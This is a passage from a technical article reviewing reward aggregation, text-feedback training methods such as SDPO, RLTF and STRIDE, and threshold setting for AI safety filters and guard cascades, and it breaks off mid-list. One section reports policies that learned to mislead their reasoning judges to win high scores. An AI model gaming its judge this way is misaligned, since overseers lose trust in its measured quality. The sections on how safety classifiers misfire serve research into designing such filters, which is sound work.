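Fan and colleagues split the reward difference between two answers exactly into three parts: the difference under equal gains, the effect of unequal gains, and the remaining noise. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the summed reward ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when unequal gains favoured the better answer and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one.

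Rescaling every criterion to the same gain lowered the share of groups in perfect order from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the researchers used the true labels to rescale. Dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies their noise. Clipping extreme scores instead put 77.2% of groups in perfect order. This method finds a cluster of low scores and a cluster of high scores in each group, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside the range between these medians to the nearer one. A stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 84.9% without clipping. In GRPO training, the policy scored 52.2 on a writing benchmark with clipping and 45.8 without it.

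These ranking tests count an answer as better if it meets more criteria, whatever their importance. The polished painkiller answer, which meets four, should therefore rank above the bare warning, which meets one. Clipping brings the sum closer to this count, but it doesn't stop easy criteria from making up for a missed critical one. Counting all criteria equally may also explain why the benchmark's official weights often failed to improve the ranking.

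### Comparing answers criterion by criterion

A judge can also compare answers with each other on each criterion, which avoids needing a stable scale. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a judge compare every pair of answers in a group on every criterion. The software turns the results into win rates and applies the distance rule, using the best and worst win rates in the group as the two reference profiles. It also gives less weight to criteria that repeat each other. If the group were the polished answer and the bare warning, the data-based part of the weighting would give the warning criterion half the total weight instead of 3/7, because the four style marks rise and fall together.

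An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 59.8 when the reward was a weighted average of the same win rates. Replacing the comparisons with separate scores for each answer lowered the average to 57.9, so the comparisons mattered more than the distance rule. The same model served as judge in training and on the benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from fitting that judge's preferences.

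Comparisons also require more judge calls. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so comparing them on four criteria takes 112 calls, whereas scoring each answer once takes eight. Asking about all the criteria in one call per pair cut the judge's token use by 74% and lowered the average only to 62.2.

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) use criteria that depend on the two answers being compared. In their system, OpenRS, a judge lists the differences between the answers, writes weighted criteria about those differences, and scores each criterion from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). Software then takes the weighted average. In training, the system compares each answer with one randomly chosen answer from its group, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of answers.

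Easy criteria can still compensate for critical ones in OpenRS, but the size of each difference now affects the score. If the polished painkiller answer is slightly better on four style criteria and much worse on the warning, its score is (4 × 1 − 3 × 2)/7 = −2/7, and it loses. If the judge instead gives it +2 for each style criterion, it wins by 2/7.

OpenRS with an 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 82.6% on four tests of agreement with known preferences, compared with 77.6% for a reward model built on the same language model. A policy trained with a larger OpenRS judge averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 69.4 when the judge scored answers separately and 68.4 with an ordinary reward model. Most of the improvement over the reward model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2.

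### Choosing a rule

A weighted sum suits criteria that people would trade against each other, such as vividness and concision in a story, or tasks where breadth is the aim. On a benchmark of research questions, for example, the weighted sum beat ProRubric. A weighted sum works poorly when a rubric has one decisive criterion and many easy ones. A higher weight protects the decisive criterion only until someone adds more criteria.

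Vetoes belong on a few requirements that nothing else can compensate for and that the system can check reliably, preferably with ordinary code. A required file format or a passing software test qualifies. The kidney warning qualifies only if the judge rarely overlooks it when it is there, which a designer can measure on labelled answers. If the judge often overlooks it, a discount such as GEAR's is safer than a zero.

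Grouping works best for criteria that are useful only together, such as giving a warning and making it easy to find. Groups should be small enough that the policy sometimes meets every criterion in one. The distance rule is useful when a serious shortfall should lower the reward more than several minor ones but no criterion is absolute. MatrixReward's version suits training and selection but not a fixed threshold, because its reference profiles come from the answers being compared. If none of them contains the warning, that criterion has no effect on the reward, and the most polished answer can get a 1.

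Before building any of these, a designer should try giving the judge the full rubric and asking for one overall score, since this matched ProRubric in medicine. The judge can still return its individual marks for people to inspect, even if the training algorithm uses only the overall score.

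## Training on written feedback instead of a score alone

A test that reports only pass or fail gives a learner at most one bit of information per attempt. If a share p of attempts pass, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail score carries 1 bit of information when half the attempts pass and about 0.29 bits when 5% do. A ten-point score carries at most 3.3 bits, and less if the scores cluster near the top. With a 5% pass rate, all eight attempts in a group fail 66% of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from that group.

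Written feedback can carry much more information than a score, such as the line where a program failed and the input that caused the failure. But a longer message is not necessarily more informative. If a critic sees only the word "fail" and writes a page about the program, the page contains no more information about the program than "fail" did, by the data processing inequality. Even a well-informed critique helps only if it is correct and the learner can use it.

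### Feedback from running a program

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, turns written feedback into a separate training signal for each token. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, train a policy to write programs this way:

1. The policy writes several answers to a question.
2. Software runs each answer and returns feedback, such as "division by zero" with a line number.
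3. The same model reads the question, the feedback and, if there is one, a successful attempt at the same question. It doesn't write a new answer. It recomputes the probability of each token in its original answer.
4. Training moves the probabilities that the model gives without the feedback towards the recomputed ones.

The advantage of a token is

A_t = ln [ P(token | question, feedback, answer so far) / P(token | question, answer so far) ]

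In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is that n should not be included. If the model gave "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 before reading the feedback and 0.09 after, SDPO gives that token an advantage of ln(0.09/0.9) ≈ −2.3, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have advantages near zero. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If two of eight attempts pass, each token in a failed attempt gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 (without the division by the standard deviation), including the tokens that were right. SDPO also compares the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so it can raise the probability of a better token that the model did not write.

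On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competition programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, up from 27.9% before training. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Program output, such as error messages, was only part of the reason for SDPO's advantage. After 60 training steps, SDPO's accuracy was 39.9% with only program output as feedback, 42.6% with only the model's own successful attempts, and 48.3% with both.

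Hübotter and colleagues also averaged SDPO's token advantages into a single number per answer. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO. Some of the gain over GRPO therefore comes from using a score based on more information, which an interface limited to one score could still transmit.

In a separate set of runs, on science questions and tool use, the environment reported only right or wrong, with no written feedback, and successful attempts served as feedback for failed ones. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. This is evidence that SDPO makes better use of pass/fail results, but these runs did not test the value of sending more than pass or fail.

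Error messages should matter most when every attempt fails. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 3% of the time in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in the prompt. The nine include only problems that at least one of these methods solved, so the percentages do not apply to hard problems in general.

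### Results on new problems

The LiveCodeBench runs used the same problems for training and testing, and held back only half of each problem's test cases. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with half of the problems kept out of training (*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, 2026). The table shows the change in accuracy after 200 steps, in percentage points.

| Model | SDPO: trained problems, new test cases | SDPO: new problems | GRPO: new problems |
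|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Models trained with SDPO got better at the problems they trained on but not at others. SDPO's lead over GRPO, 48.8% to 41.2%, therefore shows faster learning of a fixed set of problems, which is useful if those are the problems that need solving. Even on those problems, GRPO overtook SDPO on both Qwen models after about 160 steps, and the original comparison stopped at 80.

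The science results also changed. After 200 steps on Qwen3-8B, SDPO and GRPO averaged about the same on the subjects used for training (66.1% and 67.0%). But training on one science subject with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other areas by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6 points.

One likely cause is that a model that has seen the solution doesn't need to express doubt. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that SDPO suppresses words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often introduce a check or a correction. When a base model (one without instruction tuning) was trained on maths with SDPO, its score fell to 0 within 20 steps. *STEPS* (2026) tried more than twelve configurations on long maths problems and also found that answers became shorter and accuracy declined. Hübotter and colleagues count shorter answers as a benefit. In their example, GRPO's answer to a chemistry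 question took 5,549 tokens, repeated itself and was wrong, while SDPO's took 764 and was right. Both views can be correct, because the same words can introduce useful checking or useless repetition.

Updating the teacher (the copy of the model that sees the feedback) can make this worse. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) describes a loop in which the student becomes more confident, the teacher picks up that confidence, and the next student becomes more confident still. A fixed teacher did better than an updated one in that paper's maths experiments. In the original coding runs, a slowly updated teacher did slightly better than a fixed one, so a designer has to test both.

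A related method gives the teacher a reference solution instead of feedback. Adhinarta and colleagues replaced that solution with one for a different problem. Qwen3-8B's average on three maths competitions was 65.0% with the right solution, 65.1% with the wrong one and 65.3% with none, so the content had no measurable effect. Any study of written feedback should include this control. Robert and Qader (2026) recommend it in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. They also recommend testing models outside the Qwen family, because even a random training signal can raise Qwen's scores. They cite timings of 20.6 seconds per training step for this method and 11.2 for GRPO.

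Models can use feedback in a prompt much more easily than they can learn from it in training. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) found that a search agent often did better when it could read feedback, but that training did not reliably produce the same improvement when the agent had no feedback to read.

### Critiques from a judge

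The results so far use program output, reference solutions or the model's own attempts as feedback. A judge's critique is available for many more tasks, but it can be wrong.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) use critiques during training to improve the answers a model later writes without them. Llama-3.1-8B answers a question, the much larger Qwen3-235B writes a critique, and the Llama model answers again. Their approach, RL from Text Feedback (RLTF), has two versions.

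*Self-distillation* trains the model to give the revised answer to the original question. The weight of each revised answer is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If 20% of first answers are right, a correct revision gets +0.8 and a wrong one −0.2. If the average reward of the revisions were subtracted instead, the weights would all be zero when every revision was right, and the model would learn nothing from the critiques that produced them.

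*Feedback modelling* adds a second training task, predicting the critique. The model can then learn from a page of critique for every failed answer, even before any attempt has succeeded. It can also use its ability to predict critiques later, to criticise and revise its own answers.

The table gives results for first answers, written without a critique. The second column is for a model trained with GRPO on both turns, with the critique in the prompt.

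| Task | GRPO | GRPO with critiques | RLTF self-distillation | RLTF feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored 1–10) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

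Simply showing critiques during training improved first answers on only one of these five tasks. RLTF produced large gains on puzzles and small gains on maths.

Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence that told the model only whether its answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. This is the best evidence here that the content of the critiques matters, because the rest of the method stayed the same. But the critic has about thirty times as many parameters as the learner, so some of the benefit may come from the critic's greater knowledge of the task, and a critic no stronger than the learner might help less.

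### Training without a reward

RLTF keeps the score and adds text to it. The *feedback-conditional policy* of Luo and colleagues removes the reward from the training objective. The model learns to produce a response given the question and the feedback that the response received. At test time, the user supplies the feedback they would like the answer to earn. If o is the response, x the question and c the feedback, the ideal model follows

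P(o | x, c) ∝ P₀(o | x) · P(c | x, o)

where P₀ is the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes complete and incomplete answers equally often, and the judge writes "clear and complete" about 80% of the complete ones and 20% of the others. Asked for an answer that fits this comment, the ideal model writes a complete one 80% of the time. A second stage repeats the process with new answers and new feedback.

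This method performed about as well as GRPO. It averaged 38.7% accuracy on five maths benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for GRPO trained on scores from the same judge, GPT-5-nano. These tests check only final answers, so they may miss other things the model learned from the comments. The clearer benefit was that comments in the prompt could control the model's output. After the first stage, the model scored 68.5% on MATH500 when the prompt contained a fully positive comment and 17.1% when it contained a fully negative one. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the model's answers contained code, compared with 22.7% with the positive comment.

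The method still depends on scores in places. The software used GPT-5-nano's scores to collect positive comments, and it used correctness labels to choose one right and one wrong answer per question for the first stage. When the desired feedback praised conciseness, answers became shorter, earned more such praise and then became shorter again. Removing comments about length stopped answers from shrinking. The quality of the comments made a fairly small difference. Casual comments in the style of an ordinary user gave 32.8% on the maths benchmarks, and professional reviews gave 35.3% under the same settings.

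### Feedback on individual steps

In *STRIDE*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a second model, the verifier, to comment on each step of a solution. When the verifier correctly judges a solution wrong, the software finds the first step that the verifier marked as faulty. It then restarts the policy from that step and from every earlier one, with the verifier's comments in the prompt. The reward depends only on whether the new final answer is correct.

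The closest test of compression compares STRIDE with TANGO, an earlier system that also trains a verifier but converts the verifier's comments into a score for each step. The two verifiers were about equally accurate. With Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, the average on five maths benchmarks was 37.0% with GRPO, 46.1% with TANGO and 51.1% with STRIDE. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 32.3%, 33.5% and 36.0%, respectively.

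STRIDE also differs from TANGO in restarting solutions, so the words do not account for the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects on MATH-500:

| Where the policy restarts | Without comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
| No restart (ordinary training) | 74.6% | – |
| First faulty step only | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Every step up to the first faulty one | 79.1% | 84.6% |

Comments added 3.7 points with one restart and 5.5 with several. Without comments, restarting from several places instead of one added 4.3 points. So an interface that can carry only a number could still improve results by sending the position of the first fault. Adding the verifier's step scores to the reward lowered the best result to 82.6%.

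### When the critique is wrong

The verifier's comments were poor at first. By GPT-5's assessment, the verifier correctly located 8% of errors early in training and 68% later. STRIDE tolerates this because a wrong comment earns no reward by itself, and if every restart fails, the policy doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues call this a guarantee of harmless improvement, which is too strong. Some restarts may succeed despite a wrong comment, and training on those may teach the policy to ignore the verifier. A solution can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

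RLTF's self-distillation has a similar check, since a revision's weight depends on its reward. SDPO and the feedback-conditional policy have no such check. SDPO trains the model towards what it would have written after reading the feedback, and Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that misleading feedback can make it fail. The risk is smaller with program errors, which record what happened. But if a judge wrongly complains that the painkiller answer lacks a kidney warning, SDPO could train the model to give the warning twice.

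No program can check open-ended answers like this one, so the reward in RLTF would itself come from a judge, and the reliability of the check would depend on that judge's score.

### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study of whether a judge that reasons at length is safe enough to supply that score. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard. Smaller judges, some of which reasoned before scoring, learned from its scores and then supplied the rewards for training policies.

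Training with judges that did not reason led to the familiar over-optimisation, and the gold judge's scores eventually fell. With reasoning judges, its scores kept rising, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to mislead the judges instead of answering well. The same outputs also misled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the problem did not fix it.

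A study that relied only on the gold score would have counted this training as a success. Agreement with the gold judge before training also failed to predict how training would turn out. Krippendorff's α was 0.893 for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge and 0.897 for a 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics without reasoning, but the gold judge's scores fell only for policies trained with the second judge.

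The reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning, so they may have picked up its weaknesses as well as its skill. Policies trained with judges that skipped this step showed the usual decline. The reasoning judges also used as many GPUs as the policy's training. A designer who uses such a judge should still have people read a sample of the highest-scoring outputs throughout training.

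### Whether the stated reasons explain the score

A true critique may still not be *faithful*, that is, it may not describe what drove the score. Suppose a judge gives the painkiller answer a 4 because the answer is long, but writes that the kidney warning is missing. The warning really is missing, so the policy can still learn something useful, but the critique will mislead an auditor who wants to know how the judge scores answers. If the judge had instead written that it marks down long answers, the critique would help the auditor but do little for the patient, who needs the kidney warning.

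Reasons that a judge writes after the score cannot have influenced it. Reasons written first can influence the score, but they may also justify a verdict the model already favoured. Agreement on verdicts is weak evidence about the reasons behind them, as the comparison of models with clinicians showed.

Editing the answer is a more direct test. The designer adds the kidney warning, keeps the length the same, and asks for a new score. Then they shorten the original answer without changing its content and have that scored too. If shortening raises the score and adding the warning does not, length is determining the score, even if the critique lists other reasons. Scores vary between runs, so the designer has each version scored several times.

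An unfaithful critique can cause harm when training uses it together with the score. In RLTF's self-distillation, the model would follow the critique and add the warning, which makes the answer longer. If the judge then scores the revision below the average of the first answers, the revision gets a negative weight, and training makes the model less likely to include the warning.

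## Setting thresholds in safety filters

A safety filter compresses a judgment twice, first into a score and then into "allow" or "block". If the threshold is 0.02, the filter blocks both a message that scores 0.03 and one that scores 0.97, although the first is probably harmless.

### The threshold that follows from the costs

Suppose the guard outputs the probability p that a message is harmful. Let C_b be the cost of blocking a harmless message and C_m the cost of missing a harmful one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_b, and allowing has an expected cost of p · C_m. Blocking is cheaper when

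p > C_b / (C_b + C_m)

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false block, the right threshold is 1/50, or 0.02. The common default of 0.5 is right only when the two mistakes are equally bad.

The formula requires a calibrated probability. If only one in 1,000 of the messages that score 0.02 is harmful, blocking such a message has an expected loss of 0.999, about 20 times the expected loss of 0.049 from allowing it. A designer without calibrated probabilities can instead try many cut-offs on labelled messages and keep the one with the lowest total loss, as long as the labelled messages resemble real traffic.

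Some guard models' scores assume a fixed share of harmful messages. LLaDA-Guard, the guard model in *Safety Reconstructed*, compares how well a text fits the labels "unsafe" and "safe", then converts the difference into a probability by assuming that both labels are equally common. If the share of harmful messages is instead π, Bayes' rule can correct the score by multiplying its odds by π/(1 − π). For example, if one message in 1,000 is harmful, an output of 0.99 has its odds reduced from 99:1 to about 0.099:1, which is a probability of 9%. To block messages with at least a 2% probability of being harmful, the filter would need a cut-off of about 0.95 on the raw output.

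### Base rates

Even a good guard makes mostly false blocks when harmful messages are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For 100,000 messages, the results are:

| | 0.1% of traffic is harmful | 10% of traffic is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages blocked | 90 | 9,000 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 999 | 900 |
| Share of blocked messages that are harmful | 8% | 91% |

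A filter can be worth using even if only 8% of what it blocks is harmful. This one reduces misses from 100 to 10 but adds 999 false blocks. If a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false block, the filter reduces total harm from 100 × 49 = 4,900 to 10 × 49 + 999 = 1,489. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it raises the total from 100 to 1,009.

Benchmarks tend to overstate the share of flagged items that are harmful, because harmful cases are far more common in benchmarks than in real traffic. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested email filters on a collection in which about half of the messages were spam or phishing. With a fine-tuned BERT model (a small, older language model) as the filter, 99.2% of the flagged emails were unwanted. When the share of unwanted mail was reduced to 2%, the figure fell to 70.7% with the same model and threshold.

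Base rates also explain a choice of weights that looks backwards at first. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's filters for requests that could help a cyberattack. They choose the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic weigh ten times as much as missed attacks. But these are weights on rates, and the expected cost per message is

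π · C_m · (miss rate) + (1 − π) · C_b · (false-positive rate)

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false block and about 0.2% of traffic is harmful, the false-positive rate gets ten times the weight of the miss rate, so a designer who copies such weights should check what base rate they imply.

An overall false-positive rate can also hide which users are wrongly blocked most often. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of short ordinary requests but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Their overall error measure gives a false alarm on a security question one twenty-fifth the weight of one on ordinary traffic. This trade-off may be reasonable for most users, but security professionals bear most of the false blocks.

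### Likelihood and severity

The cost formula gives one threshold only if all misses are equally bad. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes each score from the company's free moderation model as the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the content belongs to a category such as harassment or violence. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The 0.86 means the frame very probably shows violence, but it does not measure how bad the violence is.

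The numbers in Azure's content filter measure severity, which Microsoft defines by how serious the consequences of showing the content would be. The text model grades severity from 0 to 7, while the filter settings in Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for deploying models, use four levels: safe, low, medium and high.

The two scales are easy to confuse. In a post on Microsoft's support forum titled *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, a developer, Jimstacy2 (2024), asked how to convert OpenAI's scores into Azure's levels. A Microsoft employee correctly replied that no direct conversion exists, but suggested a rough one: below 0.3 is safe or low, 0.3 to 0.7 is medium, and above 0.7 is high. Under this rule, a message 95% likely to be a mild insult is rated high severity, while one 10% likely to contain instructions for a weapon is rated safe or low. Azure's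 default setting at the time blocked medium and above, so a filter using this rule would block the insult and pass the possible weapon instructions.

Separate thresholds for each category avoid this. If a false block costs 1, a missed insult costs 0.25 and missed weapon instructions cost 999, the formula gives thresholds of 0.8 for insults and 0.001 for weapons. When severity varies within a category, the filter needs a probability for each level k. It should then block if

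Σ_k P(k) · C_k > P(safe) · C_b

where C_k is the cost of missing content at level k and the sum leaves out the safe level. A single severity level cannot supply these probabilities.

Shortening the severity scale loses more information. Azure can shorten its scale to levels 0, 2, 4 and 6, and Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* shows that it does this by merging neighbouring levels, so that 4 and 5 both become 4. A system that receives only the shortened scale cannot block level 5 and above without also blocking level 4.

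### Reading a moderation score

In its guide, OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. For instance, a refusal can trigger a flag because it mentions the harmful thing it refuses to help with. OpenAI suggests using the overall yes-or-no flag for a first decision and the category scores for routing, logs and human review.

The 2024 forum answer also included a warning that OpenAI's scores are not probabilities. The current guide omits this warning but gives no evidence that the scores are calibrated. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports only how well the scores rank content, using the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect). The values run from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Some of this spread may come from how common each category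 was in the test data, since rare categories tend to get lower values. To use the cost formula, a designer first has to calibrate each category's scores on labelled messages.

A low score can also mean that the model did not check the input for that category. Several categories, including harassment and hate, apply only to text, and the guide states that they get a score of 0 when a developer sends only an image. A separate field lists the types of input behind each score, so a consumer should read that field before treating a 0 as a clean result. If the moderation step fails during a request to generate text, the response can contain an error instead of scores, and the designer has to decide whether the filter then allows or blocks the content.

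Thresholds may need resetting when the model changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. In the guide's example output, the model field contains only "omni-moderation-latest", so logging that field would not reveal an upgrade, but scoring a fixed set of test messages every day would. For language models that act as filters, Bista and colleagues similarly advise rescoring and recalibrating after any change to the model or the prompt.

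### Scores with no usable middle

A threshold can only separate messages that have different scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares a guard that writes out its reasoning with ResponseGuard, which outputs a probability directly. They detected harmful responses about equally well, with an F1 of 76.6 for the reasoning guard and 77.3 for ResponseGuard. But 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1, and when Na capped false positives at 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

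Suppose 5% of harmless messages and 85% of harmful ones score exactly 1. A filter that blocks at 1 would wrongly block five times as many harmless messages as permitted, and the cut-off can't be raised because 1 is the highest score. Averaging the guard's verdicts over several runs would hardly help here. When Na had the guard write new reasoning for the same input, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, so nearly all the averages would still be 0 or 1.

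ResponseGuard's scores had an *expected calibration error* of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. This measure groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict, compared with about 10 seconds for the reasoning guard. Na tested only one reasoning guard, so others may behave differently, but the result fits the earlier finding that judges' score distributions narrow when they write an explanation before scoring.

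General-purpose models can produce too few distinct scores for a filter's threshold to be set precisely. When asked for the probability that an email was phishing, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o gave 10, while BERT produced 1,176. Bista and colleagues used validation emails to set a cut-off for Claude, aiming for 1% false positives, but it flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression did not change this result, because neither can separate emails with the same score.

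They then set the cut-offs with conformal prediction, using the scores of 2,000 legitimate emails. Each cell in the table gives the share of unwanted emails caught and the actual false-positive rate.

| Permitted false positives | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.8% / 0.1% | 4.0% / 0.0% | 56.4% / 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 99.2% / 0.3% | 72.9% / 0.2% | 56.4% / 0.1% |
| 1% | 99.5% / 0.6% | 87.5% / 0.8% | 56.4% / 0.1% |
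| 5% | 99.9% / 5.2% | 87.5% / 0.8% | 88.7% / 1.5% |
| 10% | 100% / 9.7% | 97.0% / 6.0% | 95.3% / 6.7% |

Claude's results are the same at the 1% and 5% limits because no score lies between them. The conformal method picks a safe step on this coarse scale but can't add new steps, whereas averaging several runs can. With random sampling, the average of three GPT-4o runs took 105 different values, compared with 33 for one run. At about 0.5% false positives, the share of unwanted emails caught rose from 28.5% to 73.2%. BERT's figures are less impressive than they look, since it had trained on emails from the same collections.

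### Calibration across guard models

Guards with smoother scores are often badly calibrated too. *Safety Reconstructed* compares guards on seven sets of prompts and responses. In the table, ranking is the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 uses a fixed threshold of 0.5, and the last column covers harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

| Guard | Average calibration error | Range across datasets | Ranking | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged |
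|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.019–0.160 | 92.7 | 84.9 | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.025–0.266 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.021–0.238 | 92.7 | 84.8 | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.032–0.269 | 94.1 | 82.8 | 20% |

Of the four models, Qwen3Guard ranks messages best but has a lower F1 than LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard. A different threshold might remove much of that difference. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, has the second-best calibration but the worst ranking, and changing the threshold cannot improve its ranking.

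Every guard in the table is well calibrated on some datasets and poorly calibrated on others. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average error, but on OpenAI's moderation dataset its error is 0.160, compared with 0.071 for Llama Guard 3. These averages also cover the whole range of scores, so a designer who sets a threshold of 0.02 has to check separately whether messages that score about 0.02 are harmful 2% of the time.

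### Checking a response more than once

Many filters check a response repeatedly as the model writes it, and each check could wrongly block it. If a guard checks after every sentence, with a 1% false-positive rate per check and independent errors, a harmless response of twenty sentences has an 18% chance of being blocked. Successive checks read mostly the same text, so their errors are correlated and the real figure would be lower, but it can still be large.

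Na ran ResponseGuard after every sentence with a threshold of 0.5. It stopped 95.0% of harmful responses before they finished, typically after 7% of the text, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless responses. Designers should therefore set a streaming filter's threshold using results for whole responses, counting a harmless response as a false positive if any check flags it.

### A third outcome

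A filter can send doubtful messages to a person. Suppose a review costs r and always gets the right answer. Review is then cheaper than allowing when p > r/C_m, and cheaper than blocking when p < 1 − r/C_b. If a false block costs 1, a miss costs 49 and a review costs 0.2, the filter should

- allow messages below about 0.004
- review those between 0.004 and 0.8
- block those above 0.8.

The review band shrinks as r, the penalty assigned to each review, increases. At r = 0.98, it narrows to a single point, the old threshold of 0.02. If the reviewers have too little time, the designer can raise r until the number of cases is manageable.

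This band is far from symmetrical around 0.5, so a guard's least confident cases are not always the ones that most need review. Na reports that when ResponseGuard declines the least confident half of cases, its error rate on the rest falls from 17.2% to 5.5%. But that test measures confidence as distance from 0.5 and counts both kinds of error equally. A message with a 5% chance of being harmful would count as a confident "safe", although it falls within the band and should go to a reviewer.

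Bista and colleagues propose four outcomes, based on the share of legitimate emails that score at least as high as the new one. If the share is above 10%, the email passes. Between 1% and 10% it goes to an analyst, between 0.5% and 1% it goes to a specialist, and at 0.5% or below the filter blocks it, but staff can undo the block. Making a block reversible lowers C_b, which justifies a lower threshold. The workload could still be too high. At a company that gets 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing, up to 4,950 legitimate emails a day could be sent for review or blocked.

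A review band also depends on how well the scores transfer to new kinds of input. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tuned a confidence cut-off on development data so that their guard would decide at least 80% of cases and defer the rest. They then applied the cut-off to three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats, such as logs of agents using tools, and compared the guard with and without extra training to improve its calibration. That training shows the guard the same case as a prompt, a conversation and an agent log, and penalises it when its confidence in one format exceeds its average reliability on the others.

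| Benchmark | Cases decided, without calibration training | Cases decided, with it | F1 on decided cases, without | F1 on decided cases, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 73% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 78% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 41% | 76% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

Without the extra training, the guard would send reviewers 58% to 66% of cases when they expected at most 20%. That version has a higher F1 because it decides only the easier cases. Pham and colleagues would have to compare the two versions at the same share of decided cases to find out which better detects its own mistakes. The results do show that the calibrated guard keeps the reviewers' workload much closer to plan.

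### Cascades

A *cascade* sends some cases from a model that uses little computation to a stronger one, as when uncertain answer pairs are sent to DeepSeek-R1. Google DeepMind's cascade starts with a probe that adds almost no computation because it reads the chatbot's activations. In experiments by Kramár and colleagues, requests that score below a lower threshold pass, those that score above an upper threshold count as attacks, and the rest go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads each request and gives a verdict.

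The weighted error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Flash alone. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash brought the error below both, although the error bars are wide. Sending many more raised it again, presumably because the probe gets some cases right that Flash gets wrong. The researchers point out that a band centered on the probe's threshold is not the best choice, which matches the cost calculation for human review.

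Anthropic's cascade for its Claude models mainly targets help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it works:

1. A linear probe reads Claude's activations and scores every exchange as Claude writes.
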